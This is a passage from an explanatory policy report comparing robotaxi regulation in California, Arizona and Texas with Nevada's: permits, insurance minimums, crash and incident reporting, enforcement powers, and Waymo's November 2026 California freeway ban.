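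Congress could limit Nevada's powers further. Federal law already prevents a state from setting its own standard for an aspect of a car's performance that a federal safety standard covers. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems unless their rules matched federal ones. The Senate didn't pass it. House members put forward a new bill under the same name in 2026, which will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

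A law like the 2017 bill could override Nevada's requirement that a driverless car be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition, because that is a performance rule. It would probably leave registration, insurance and traffic law to the state, and the Authority could still issue permits and require companies to file their fares. Nevada would lose less control than a state that writes its own detailed safety rules, because Nevada's DMV already lacks the power to add any.

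## How California compares

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV) can immediately order a company's driverless cars off some or all roads if it finds that they are an imminent hazard. Neither of Nevada's regulators clearly has this power. The California DMV used it on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. California also requires much more evidence before a car may drive empty. Even so, Waymo opened to the public in San Diego 13 days before Las Vegas.

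California divides regulation between two agencies, much as Nevada does. The California DMV decides which companies may operate cars without a human driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission ("the commission") decides which may charge passengers.

### Three permits to drive

Nevada accepts a manufacturer's statement that its car meets the law, while California requires the manufacturer to obtain three permits in sequence, under rules that the DMV revised on 28 April 2026. Each of the two testing stages requires 50,000 miles of driving, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

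| Permit | Person in the driver's seat | Main evidence for the application | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Required | Tests under controlled conditions; a safety case | No |
| Driverless testing | Not required | 50,000 miles with a test driver; the past year's crashes, system failures and hard braking; a plan for first responders | No |
| Deployment without a driver | Not required | 50,000 miles of driverless testing; the past year's crashes, hard braking and stranded cars; a safety case | Yes, with the commission's permission |

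A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists what it must cover, including cybersecurity, maintenance and the staff who help cars remotely. The manufacturer writes the safety case, so California also depends on what manufacturers say about themselves. But the DMV can bring in outside experts to review the argument, and can reject it. Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV approves a deployment permit only when satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk of death or injury. For a driverless car, the DMV must also give the public 30 days' notice before approving the permit.

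Ten cars driving 150 miles a day each would meet the 50,000-mile minimum in only about five weeks. That distance is too short to show that a car is safe. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 in 50,000 miles. A car no safer than a human driver would complete the stage without an injury crash about 83 percent of the time. The records of system failures and hard braking are more useful because such events are much more common than injuries.

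A company with a California deployment permit still needs the state DMV's approval to add a new area, type of road or vehicle model, or to raise its cars' top speed by more than 15 mph. It must drive another 25,000 test miles before applying. Nevada's DMV certifies a vehicle's make, model and year but doesn't approve areas. Neither state lists new software alone as a reason for a new approval.

California's wording on traffic law is better than Nevada's, which leaves it unclear whether an empty car must be capable of obeying traffic law. In California, a manufacturer must certify that its system is designed to follow state and local traffic rules, except when breaking one would make people safer. For example, a Waymo Ojai may cross a solid line to avoid hitting a child.

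### Permission to charge

A company testing autonomous vehicles in California may carry members of the public, but it may not charge them or receive compensation for the ride from anyone else. If a hotel paid Zoox to drive its guests in test cars, Zoox would break California's rule even though the guests rode free. Nevada's law leaves open whether a company may accept such a payment.

To charge for driverless rides in California, a company needs deployment permits from both the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission. The commission also issues pilot permits, which allow free rides. Unlike Nevada, California requires applicants for driverless deployment to submit a passenger safety plan explaining how they will protect riders when no driver is aboard.

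A company that wants to change its plan files an "advice letter", which other parties can protest. The commission's staff can approve the letter without a vote by the commissioners. Certain parties may then ask the commissioners to review the decision, but the approval stays in force in the meantime, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. Nevada's process was more public in this respect, since its commissioners voted on Waymo's permit at an open meeting.

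The commission's extra permit hasn't satisfied San Francisco. In a challenge to the commission's 2023 approval of Waymo's service, the city's transport agency, SFMTA, argued that the commission had applied minimum requirements without asking whether they were enough. By 7 August 2023, the commission had evidence that driverless cars had impeded first responders more than 50 times, sometimes by driving over fire hoses.

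### San Diego and Las Vegas side by side

| | San Diego | Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo announced its plans | November 2025 | 3 November 2025 |
| Permission to drive | The California DMV authorised the area in 2025 | Self-certification, on a confidential date |
| Request to charge | Filed 28 January 2026 | Public notice on 16 June 2026 |
| Driverless rides for employees | Due "soon" on 8 July 2026 | Due "soon" on 8 July 2026 |
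| Approval to charge | 14 August 2026, by the commission's staff | 20 August 2026, by the Authority's commissioners |
| First public riders | 1 September 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
| Service area | About 50 square miles at launch | 24 square miles in October |

The DMV's authorisation came first, as Fox Business' *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* reported. It predates the 2026 rules, so the San Diego case is little help in judging how hard the new 25,000-mile requirement is to meet.

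The commission took longer, deciding on Waymo's request after 198 days. Waymo filed it on 28 January, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026), and the commission suspended it for further review, at first until June and later until 25 September. The commission issued its decision on 14 August (CPUC, 2026). The request covered Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, its use of the Ojai and a territory much larger than San Diego. The approved territory spans 18 counties, from Sonoma, north of San Francisco, to the Mexican border (full list in Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, 2026).

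California's review probably didn't delay San Diego by much, though it was slow compared with the 65 days between Nevada's public notice and its vote. On 8 July, Waymo was only about to start driving in San Diego without a specialist (*From the road*, 2026). It opened to the public there 55 days later, compared with 68 days for Las Vegas. The wait may have mattered more around San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo already ran a driverless service and wanted to extend it.

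As in Las Vegas, Waymo invited San Diego riders on a rolling basis and used Ojais, according to KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*.

### Insurance

Both states require $5 million in insurance or other security for testing. Nevada lowers the requirement to $1.5 million per crash during paid trips, and to the ordinary minimum for a registered car when the vehicle has no booking. California keeps the $5 million requirement for deployed vehicles, whether or not they are booked.

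In the $2 million crash in Spring Valley, Nevada would have required an empty Ojai waiting for a request to carry only enough insurance to pay $70,000. If the same crash had happened in San Diego, California would have required enough security to pay all the victims.

California's bond is also more useful to an injured person. In California, a company that chooses a bond for deployment needs one that covers a final court judgment for a collision if the company doesn't pay it. Nevada's standard testing bond might not cover a collision caused by a badly judged left turn.

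Nevada's rule could be better for victims after several serious crashes, because its $1.5 million minimum applies to each crash. California's rules refer to the company's ability to pay "a judgment or judgments" and don't increase the amount for a larger fleet, so its $5 million minimum seems to cover all crashes combined. Four crashes that each caused $1.5 million in damage would total $6 million and exceed it. A policy could provide more than the minimum.

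### Crash reports, mileage and stranded cars

Until April 2026, California, like Nevada now, required companies to report crashes to the DMV during testing but not during deployment. Companies reported deployment crashes anyway, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing.

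When the federal standing order requires a report of a crash in California, the company must now also give the California DMV the full text of that report by the federal deadline. The DMV can then ask for camera footage and sensor data from the 30 seconds before the crash. The California duty continues if NHTSA rescinds its order, but the rule doesn't mention the order expiring, as it could in April 2028. A company could argue that the duty would end if the order expired, but the rule is plainly meant to keep the reports coming.

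California also requires companies with deployment permits to report each car's mileage every quarter. Las Vegas residents can't find this information for Waymo's cars in their city. California's reports allowed the Assembly's paper to include Waymo's mileage in the state, which was 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

Another quarterly report covers "immobilizations", in which a car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue driving itself, and needs somebody to retrieve it or to drive it in person or remotely. The definition excludes a car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes and then drives away by itself.

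The report could leave out many stops. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The Assembly's paper gives the power cut as an example of immobilization but also notes that the cars eventually finished their trips. If most did so without a human taking over the driving, most of those stops wouldn't belong in the report.

California requires hard braking to be reported only during testing and only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. If an Ojai carrying a paying passenger braked suddenly and injured them without hitting anything, Waymo would not have to file a hard-braking report in California, just as in Nevada.

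### Police notices

Since 1 July 2026, California police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. At a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers. The company has 72 hours to report the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous.

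Under the rule, the company only has to pass on the notice, information about the incident, or both. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes this more broadly, as a duty to respond within 72 hours.

The notice carries no fine, which is one complaint in the Assembly's paper. Another, that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, is true only when the officer stops the car. The DMV then depends on the company to report its own violation. If the officer doesn't stop the car, the officer must send copies to the DMV and the company within 72 hours.

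Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety, was less troubled by the missing fine. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, he said that a few hundred dollars means little to a big company and that what happens afterwards matters more. By that standard, the notice is probably more useful than a Nevada traffic ticket. Waymo can pay a ticket and do nothing more, but notices accumulate at an agency that can restrict its permit.

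If a Waymo Ojai passed a stopped school bus in Las Vegas without hitting anyone, no one would have to report it to either state agency. If the same thing happened in San Diego and an officer saw it, California's DMV would learn of it within days. If only a parent saw it and posted a video, the DMV could still send Waymo a "preliminary information notice" demanding an explanation, because California's rules allow it to act on credible reports from the public or online.

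### Fire crews and emergency calls

During the San Francisco power cut, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to certify that trained staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Those staff must understand the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Nevada's Authority also requires a 24-hour emergency contact, but its announcement did not include a time limit for answering calls.

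California's emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area. The company must send the instruction to its fleet within two minutes, but the cars may take longer to leave if they are stuck in traffic.

The company has 30 business days to set up the arrangement after an emergency agency asks for it, so a fire department that first asks on the day of a wildfire will have to use the telephone instead.

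### The suspension of Cruise

The California DMV saw why smaller penalties were useful when it dealt with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2023, just after the commission allowed Cruise to sell rides around the clock, Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could then only suspend or revoke a permit. It didn't want to shut down the service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

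On 2 October, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, after claims that the company had shown a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service.

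California's 2026 rules let its DMV order restrictions that it had to negotiate in 2023. The DMV can cut a fleet, shorten its hours, limit its roads or weather, or require a person in each car. It can also suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information or if the driving system is under an open federal recall, though a recall suspension covers only the recalled cars. The penalty section of Nevada's chapter 482A gives that state's DMV none of these powers.

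### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo began carrying selected members of the public on Bay Area freeways in November 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Its cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May 2026, and the restrictions and corrective work that followed didn't solve the problem.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. A driver's video of it spread widely.

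The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, blamed "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. The order covers both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). It doesn't seem to cover testing with a driver in the seat, which would let Waymo test a fix on freeways.

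The public learned of the order only on 17 November. Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the company had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Las Vegas had no such rides, so the pause didn't affect riders there. San Diego had none either, and the order closed roads there that Waymo wasn't yet offering to passengers.

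Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions near the Route 101 works, and that it had paused elsewhere to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

#### Whether the order was lawful

The order didn't require an injury. An "imminent hazard" is an operating condition with a substantial likelihood that a severe injury may occur if operations continue while the DMV investigates, so the DMV doesn't have to wait for a car to hit a construction worker. Waymo could argue that one mishandled closure among many freeway trips doesn't make severe injury substantially likely. The DMV's answer is that the same thing had happened in May and the corrections hadn't worked.

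Waymo has a more technical argument based on a drafting error, but the error shouldn't matter. Section 228.22, on immediate restrictions of a deployment permit, refers to a hazard from the company's "testing", although a deployed car is by definition not in testing. Section 228.24 separately allows immediate restrictions when deployment poses an imminent hazard.

The DMV also had limited discretion. Under the rules, it "shall" act on an imminent hazard when the permit is for testing, but only "may" when the permit is for deployment. Once it had found that driverless freeway driving was an imminent hazard, it had to restrict the testing permit in some way, and it would have been strange to leave paying passengers on the same roads.

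Waymo had five days after receiving the order to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. Waymo has said publicly that it is working with the state to resume, which suggests it isn't preparing to contest the order.

#### How Waymo can return

To resume driving on freeways, Waymo must submit data showing how it has dealt with the fault. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. The rules set no deadline for that decision and no required number of trouble-free miles, so Waymo can't easily predict when it can return.

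The stoppage was Waymo's second on California freeways in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV could reasonably ask for better evidence this time. On 20 November, freeway service was still on hold nationwide (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*). Waymo's cars continued to serve city streets. Outside California, the pause was voluntary, and the California order doesn't prevent Waymo from ending it there.

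### What cities and airports can do

The California DMV's rules give cities information but no veto. Before testing or deploying driverless cars, a company must tell local authorities which roads it will use, when it will start, and its days and hours of operation. For testing, it must also give the number of vehicles. Nevada's DMV doesn't require a company that certifies its own cars for operation to share this information, which Clark County would presumably like to have.

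California cities can also file objections with the commission, but it can approve a service despite them. San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the commission in January 2023 to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. The commission approved the service that August, and San Francisco then asked it to put the approval on hold.

A city's emergency officials have more direct power. A San Diego fire commander can order every Waymo away from a burning building, even though the mayor can't use the DMV's rules to keep Waymo out of the city.

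Airports in both states decide for themselves when Waymo can come in, as Clark County's Department of Aviation did in Nevada. San Francisco International Airport ran a pilot programme with Waymo from September 2025 before approving passenger service on 29 January 2026, at first for selected riders (SFO, 2026).

### Protection or delay

The best evidence for California's system is what regulators did after companies had their permits. The DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road, and it took Waymo's off freeways before one hit a worker. The evidence that the permit stages themselves protect people is weaker, because Waymo had passed all of them by the time its cars stopped across San Francisco in the power cut and drove into the Route 101 closure. Testing might reasonably omit a citywide power cut, but construction zones are common enough that a good test should find the problem.

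Another argument concerns public trust. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which the Assembly's paper cites, 81 percent of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61 percent said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The group campaigns for such requirements, so the second figure deserves some caution.

The argument against the stages is that if Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road leads to more injuries. When it opened in San Diego, Waymo claimed 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. Suppose the commission's 198-day review had kept 50 cars out of service, each of which would have driven 150 miles a day. They would have covered about 1.5 million miles and, on Waymo's national figures for all injury crashes, had four or five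 fewer such crashes than human drivers would over the same distance. That estimate assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person and that the cars were ready in January, which they weren't in San Diego.

California's permit stages probably burden newcomers more than Waymo. In June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver in California, but only six had ever received a permit for driverless testing, and only Waymo could run a driverless service for the public. That summer Nevada cleared four companies to charge for driverless rides. California's process may be keeping out weak systems or discouraging companies with good ones. Crash rates for Waymo's competitors in Las Vegas would help to show which, but Nevada keeps the trip counts needed to calculate them confidential.

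## How Arizona and Texas compare

Much like Nevada, Arizona and Texas let a company run driverless cars once it has told the state in writing that the cars meet the law. Both license paid robotaxi rides under the laws they already had for Uber and Lyft, while Nevada wrote a separate law for them. State permits for 1,000 cars cost far less in Arizona than in Nevada, and Texas charges nothing for its permission to drive. Arizona and Texas can also take unsafe cars off the road, a power Nevada's DMV does not clearly have, but they normally have to give the company a chance to fix the fault first.

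The Texas system is new. Until 28 May 2026, a company could carry paying passengers there in driverless cars without state permission to operate them.

### Arizona's executive orders and the 2021 act

Arizona let Waymo charge passengers three years before it had a statute on driverless cars. A 2013 bill on the subject had failed, as had at least one before it, according to Arizona DOT (2025).

Arizona Governor Doug Ducey instead used executive orders, which instruct state agencies and don't need a vote. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, the first order, in 2015, told agencies to support testing and required a licensed employee, contractor or other authorised person to monitor and operate each car. A March 2018 order let companies test or operate cars with nobody inside if they first stated in writing that the car met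 the legal requirements. It also provided for suspending or revoking permission if a company broke any applicable law, according to the department.

House Bill 2813 turned much of the 2018 order into statute in 2021, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. The bill kept the written statement but made permission much harder to revoke.

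### The written statement and the police plan

Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company must file two documents before it sends out a car without a human driver. One is a written statement to the state's Department of Transportation, acknowledging that:

- the car complies with federal law and carries the required federal label, including a reference to any exemption;
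- it will achieve a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails;
- it is capable of obeying the state's traffic laws, and the company may get the ticket if it doesn't;
- it meets the state's requirements for title, registration, licensing and insurance.

Arizona also relies on self-certification, but its wording is better than Nevada's in three places. Arizona's condition on traffic law clearly covers empty cars, while Nevada's may cover only cars with an operator aboard. Arizona's label condition allows for federal exemptions, which Nevada's registration rule doesn't mention. Arizona also requires a company to state that its car *will* reach a safe state after a failure, while Nevada requires it to state only that the car can.

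Arizona requires neither filing if a licensed person in the car can take over. A level 4 prototype that can't yet stop safely by itself may therefore drive there with a technician aboard, while Nevada's statute, read literally, bans it from the road.

The second document is a law enforcement interaction plan, which goes to the Department of Transportation and the state police. It covers how officers and fire crews should deal with the car, including whom to contact about insurance and tickets. Nevada's Authority requires an emergency contact, but its chapter does not require an equivalent plan.

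The plan must follow a protocol that the state police issued on 14 May 2018. FindLaw's *§ 28-9703. Department of public safety; law enforcement protocols* (2025) lets the police revise that protocol after consulting the companies, but the filing requirement still specifies the 2018 version. If a new protocol required companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, as California does, a company could argue that its old plan still allowed it to operate.

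### Waymo's permit in Phoenix

Arizona has no special permit for selling robotaxi rides. The Arizona Legislature's *28-9704. On-demand autonomous vehicle networks* lets a robotaxi service operate under the ride-hailing law, except for rules that could only apply to a human driver.

Waymo received a ride-hailing permit in late January 2018, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Gets the OK for a Commercial Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*. The permit let its minivans pick up paying passengers anywhere in the state. Since 2021, Waymo has also needed the written statement and the police plan. Companies already running driverless cars when the act took effect had 60 days to file the plan, which gave Waymo until 28 November 2021.

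The permit now lasts three years. If that was also the term in 2018, Waymo has renewed twice and will need to do so again in early 2027.

The Arizona Legislature's *28-9552. Transportation network companies; permit; fee; agent; trade dress* requires the Arizona Department of Transportation to issue the permit to any applicant that qualifies. Nevada's Authority has the same duty, but Arizona's application requires much less. A company certifies that it meets the ride-hailing law, files a picture of the markings its cars will carry, keeps an agent in the state to receive legal papers and pays $1,000. It doesn't have to state how many cars it will use. Justia's *Arizona Administrative Code* makes the fee refundable if the department refuses the application, while the department's *Application Process* page lists it as non-refundable. The code should prevail, since a web page can't change a regulation.

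Tesla applied on 13 November 2025 and received its permit four days later, according to EVMagz. Waymo uses the same kind of permit, so InMaricopa, a local news site, was wrong to report that the permit requires someone behind the wheel and doesn't allow driverless taxis like Waymo's. Tesla needed a person in the car because its other filing, in September, covered only tests with safety drivers.

### Arizona's insurance minimums

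The Arizona Legislature's *28-4038. Transportation network services; financial responsibility requirements; survey* sets three levels of required insurance. A car waiting for a booking needs 25/50/20 coverage, the same as an empty Ojai in Las Vegas. It needs $250,000 per incident once it accepts a booking, and $1 million once the passenger is aboard.

Arizona's middle step is odd. If a car on its way to a pickup hits a pedestrian, the required coverage is a sixth of what Nevada would require and a quarter of what Arizona requires once the passenger gets in. The law seems designed mainly to protect passengers, though people outside the car are just as likely to need the money.

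A company could try to escape these amounts altogether. The section speaks of a "transportation network company driver", whom the ride-hailing law defines as an individual, and it sits outside the article that robotaxi services operate under. The argument should fail. The written statement commits the company to the state's insurance requirements, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Insurance Requirements for TNC* describes the minimums as ones that the company must maintain. ("TNC" is short for transportation network company.)

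Arizona's law also covers canceled trips, a small gap in Nevada's law. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9551. Definitions*, a trip ends when the passenger gets out "or when the trip is canceled", so it is clear which minimum applies after a cancellation.

### How Arizona can stop a fleet

The Department of Transportation can order cars off the road immediately if the company never filed its plan or statement. If the company has filed both and its cars start running red lights, the process is slower. Justia's *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025) sets out the steps:

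1. If the department has evidence that a car is probably unsafe, it may ask the company for information and set a reasonable time for the answer.
2. If it then decides that the car is "not in safe mechanical condition" and endangers people, it may send a notice that it intends to suspend the car's registration or restrict its operation.
3. The company must certify, by a date in the notice, that it has dealt with the problem, and explain how.
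4. If the company doesn't, or the department finds that the certification is untrue, the suspension or restriction begins.

A company that disputes the finding has ten days from the notice to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 60 days.

"Mechanical condition" must cover software, because the section gives "adjustments made to the automated driving system" as an example of a correction. A company might argue that a software fault doesn't count, since the phrase suggests parts like brakes and tyres.

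Arizona's department must also lift a suspension "on receipt" of the company's certification, apparently before checking whether the fix works. California's DMV can wait until the company's data satisfies it. If Arizona found that the certification was false, it could suspend the car again, but the car might be on the road in the meantime.

Apart from the order for missing paperwork and the separate rules for commercial trucks, this section is the department's only means of restricting an autonomous vehicle for safety reasons, so the department probably couldn't avoid its steps by withdrawing Waymo's ride-hailing permit over bad driving. The department can impose civil penalties for violations of the vehicle-for-hire law.

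If Waymo had kept its driverless cars on Phoenix's freeways in November 2026, the department would have had to send a notice and wait for an answer before imposing a restriction like California's.

### Crash reports and city rules in Arizona

A driver in Arizona must immediately report a crash that injures or kills someone, according to Counsel Stack's *Notice of vehicle accident; autonomous vehicles; neighborhood occupantless electric vehicles* (2026). Another state law, from the Arizona Legislature, adapts a driver's duties at the scene for cars with nobody inside. The owner must promptly contact the police, or the car must alert them. Nevada does not specify who must report a crash involving an empty car.

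Arizona's Section 28-9702 doesn't require a regular count of crashes or miles, so Phoenix residents depend on federal crash reports and what Waymo chooses to publish. Nevada's Authority does receive two summaries, but they are confidential.

Cities and counties in Arizona may not tax robotaxis, charge them fees or impose "any other requirement" on them. FindLaw's *§ 28-9706. Autonomous vehicles; fees prohibited; exceptions; enforcement* (2025) allows two exceptions for airports. They may choose where the cars wait and pick up, and they may charge reasonable fees in line with what similar companies pay, so an airport couldn't charge Waymo ten times what it charged Uber. Neither exception covers refusing a robotaxi company access to an airport, so an Arizona city that did this, unlike Clark County, would have to argue that a refusal isn't a "requirement".

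The same section bars the two state agencies from making rules that are "unreasonable or unduly burdensome". Nevada restricts its DMV more tightly by barring it from adding even reasonable requirements to those in the chapter.

### Texas before May 2026

In 2017, Texas allowed a car to drive itself with or without a human operator inside. The car had to carry a recording device and be able to obey traffic law, as Justia's *Section 545.454. Automated Motor Vehicle Operation* (2023) shows. It also had to comply with federal law and be registered and insured, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Support*.

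These conditions resemble Nevada's, but Texas didn't require anyone to certify that a car met them. A company could begin driverless service in Austin without giving the state any information beyond what ordinary car registration requires. The law also barred cities, including Austin, from regulating the cars.

As a result, nobody outside the companies knew how many robotaxis there were. Tesla launched its Texas service in June 2025, and the public first saw an official count of its cars, 42, almost a year later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026).

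### Senate Bill 2807

The count came from a register that Texas set up under Senate Bill 2807, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The bill's main requirement is that a company get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. That requirement depended on detailed rules, which took effect on 27 February 2026, and it became enforceable 90 days later, on 28 May.

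TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists what the applicant must acknowledge in writing. The car must:

- be capable of obeying the state's traffic and vehicle laws;
- have a recording device;
- have a driving system that complies with federal law;
- be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition if that system fails;
- have a Texas title and registration;
- have at least the insurance that the law requires for its type and use.

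The company must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police, a plan for first responders. TxDMV charges no fee for the authorisation, which doesn't expire. The company has 30 days to report any material change to the information in its application.

Texas's list is similar to Arizona's and, like those of Arizona and Nevada, doesn't require a minimum mileage or a test. The main difference from Nevada is what TxDMV can do afterwards.

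Counsel Stack's *Sec. 545.456. Authorization to Operate Automated Motor Vehicle* covers transport "in furtherance of a commercial enterprise", even if nobody pays a fare. Waymo's free rides for employees would need an authorisation in Houston because Waymo gives them to build a business, though they probably need no permit from Nevada's Authority. A person riding privately in their own level 4 car doesn't need the Texas authorisation.

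It is less clear whether an empty test car needs authorisation in Texas. The statute's wording seems not to require it, because the car carries neither goods nor passengers, but TxDMV's page says more broadly that companies need authorisation before operating self-driving vehicles in the state. A company that plans to carry passengers soon has little reason not to apply, because the application is free.

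### Waymo's Texas filings

Waymo had filed its first-responder plan by the time the Texas rules took effect, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). TxDMV authorised Waymo on 5 May, 23 days before the deadline, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026), a copy of the state's records. The authorisation covers the whole state, so Waymo doesn't need new approval to drive in another Texas city, as it would in California.

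The register shows how quickly fleets can grow under this system. The May figures below are the companies' first registrations, and the December figures come from Platform Aeronaut's *United States* (2026).

| Company | Date of authorisation | Cars in late May | Cars on 1 September | Cars in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 5 May | 577 | 736 | 1,259 |
| Tesla | 14 May | 42 | 314 | 1,244 |
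| Avride | 21 May | 317 | 344 | 344 |

According to Quartz, the register in May also included 47 Nuro vehicles and 35 Zoox vehicles. May Mobility had 22 cars, which were missing from the December count, and MOIA America had 12 electric Volkswagen vans.

In Texas, Tesla's fleet grew almost thirtyfold in about six months without another application, because a company there just adds each new car to its list. The December table shows Waymo with only 60 cars in Nevada, so that state's first-year limit hasn't constrained Waymo so far.

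To charge for rides, Waymo also needs a permit from a different agency, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. Since September 2025, the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Network and Delivery Network Companies* has treated a company that arranges paid robotaxi rides through its own app as a ride-hailing company. Tesla got its permit in August 2025, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The department must issue a permit to any applicant that qualifies and pays an annual fee, and it may not charge by the vehicle.

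A ride-hailing company may use driverless cars that someone else runs for it under contract, so Uber's permit can cover Waymo rides booked through Uber, as they were when Waymo's Austin service opened. Waymo still needs the authorisation to drive. Nevada would require Uber's subsidiary to hold a separate network company permit for the same arrangement.

The legislature adjusted the ride-hailing rules to suit driverless cars. Words such as "driver" now include a driverless vehicle unless the rule could only apply to a human, so Waymo doesn't have to show passengers a driver's first name and photograph. Robotaxis don't need four doors, which helps Tesla, whose Cybercab has two. They are also exempt, for reasons that are less clear, from a two-year trial of service for wheelchair users that other ride-hailing companies must run.

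Texas requires a company to disclose how it calculates fares and to show the rates before the passenger gets in, but not to file its fares. A fare increase after a football game therefore raises none of the questions it does under Nevada's rule on filed rates.

### Tickets, complaints and suspensions in Texas

Texas has the clearest rule on who gets a traffic ticket. The driving system is legally the operator, but under Counsel Stack's *Sec. 545.454. Vehicle Operators* (2026), the ticket goes to the authorisation holder or, if the car isn't running under an authorisation, to its owner. A Texas officer who stopped a robotaxi booked through Uber could look up the holder in the state's register, while an officer in Nevada might have to find out which company's software had started the car.

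TxDMV can suspend, revoke or restrict an authorisation when a car isn't in safe operating condition and endangers the public. According to Counsel Stack's *Sec. 545.459. Enforcement*, a car endangers the public only if its operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury, which means death, a substantial risk of death, permanent disfigurement or the lasting loss of a bodily function. A broken wrist that heals in six weeks probably wouldn't count.

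TxDMV seems to use two versions of this test. Its handout for police officers says that it may act if a car is driving in a way that *could* result in such an injury, while the statute says *likely*. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus could kill a child, but usually no child is crossing. One such incident therefore meets the handout's test but probably not the statute's, though twenty would make a much stronger case under the statute.

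As in Arizona, the procedure begins with a notice and a period for correcting the fault. If the company doesn't certify that it has corrected the fault, TxDMV issues a decision. The company then has ten days to ask TxDMV for a review. If it doesn't ask, the suspension starts on the 11th day, and the company can keep driving until then.

Once the decision is final, the company can ask for an independent hearing, and the suspension stays in force while it waits. But FindLaw's *§ 545.459. Enforcement* confirms that the authorisation is restored automatically if the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of TxDMV's request for one. A backlog of hearings could therefore put a dangerous fleet back on the road without anyone deciding that it was safe. California's freeway order has no similar automatic expiry.

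When enforcement began, TxDMV opened a page where anyone can submit a complaint (TxDMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026). By 1 September, it had published no closed complaints about Waymo. This is weak evidence of good driving, because TxDMV doesn't publish open complaints and says it is unlikely to act on anything short of serious injury.

Texas's licensing agency may suspend or revoke the permit to charge for rides over any violation of the ride-hailing chapter, without having to show danger. It could therefore suspend Waymo's paid service for deliberately charging more than the rates shown to passengers, while Nevada's Authority probably couldn't fine Waymo for the same conduct.

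### What Texas cities can do

Texas's ride-hailing law reserves regulation of the companies to the state and bars cities from taxing them, licensing them or setting their fares. Airports and cruise terminals may set their own rules and charge a reasonable fee, as long as these don't conflict with the law. Cities may still regulate traffic if they treat ride-hailing vehicles like all others. Nevada has a similar rule for Clark County.

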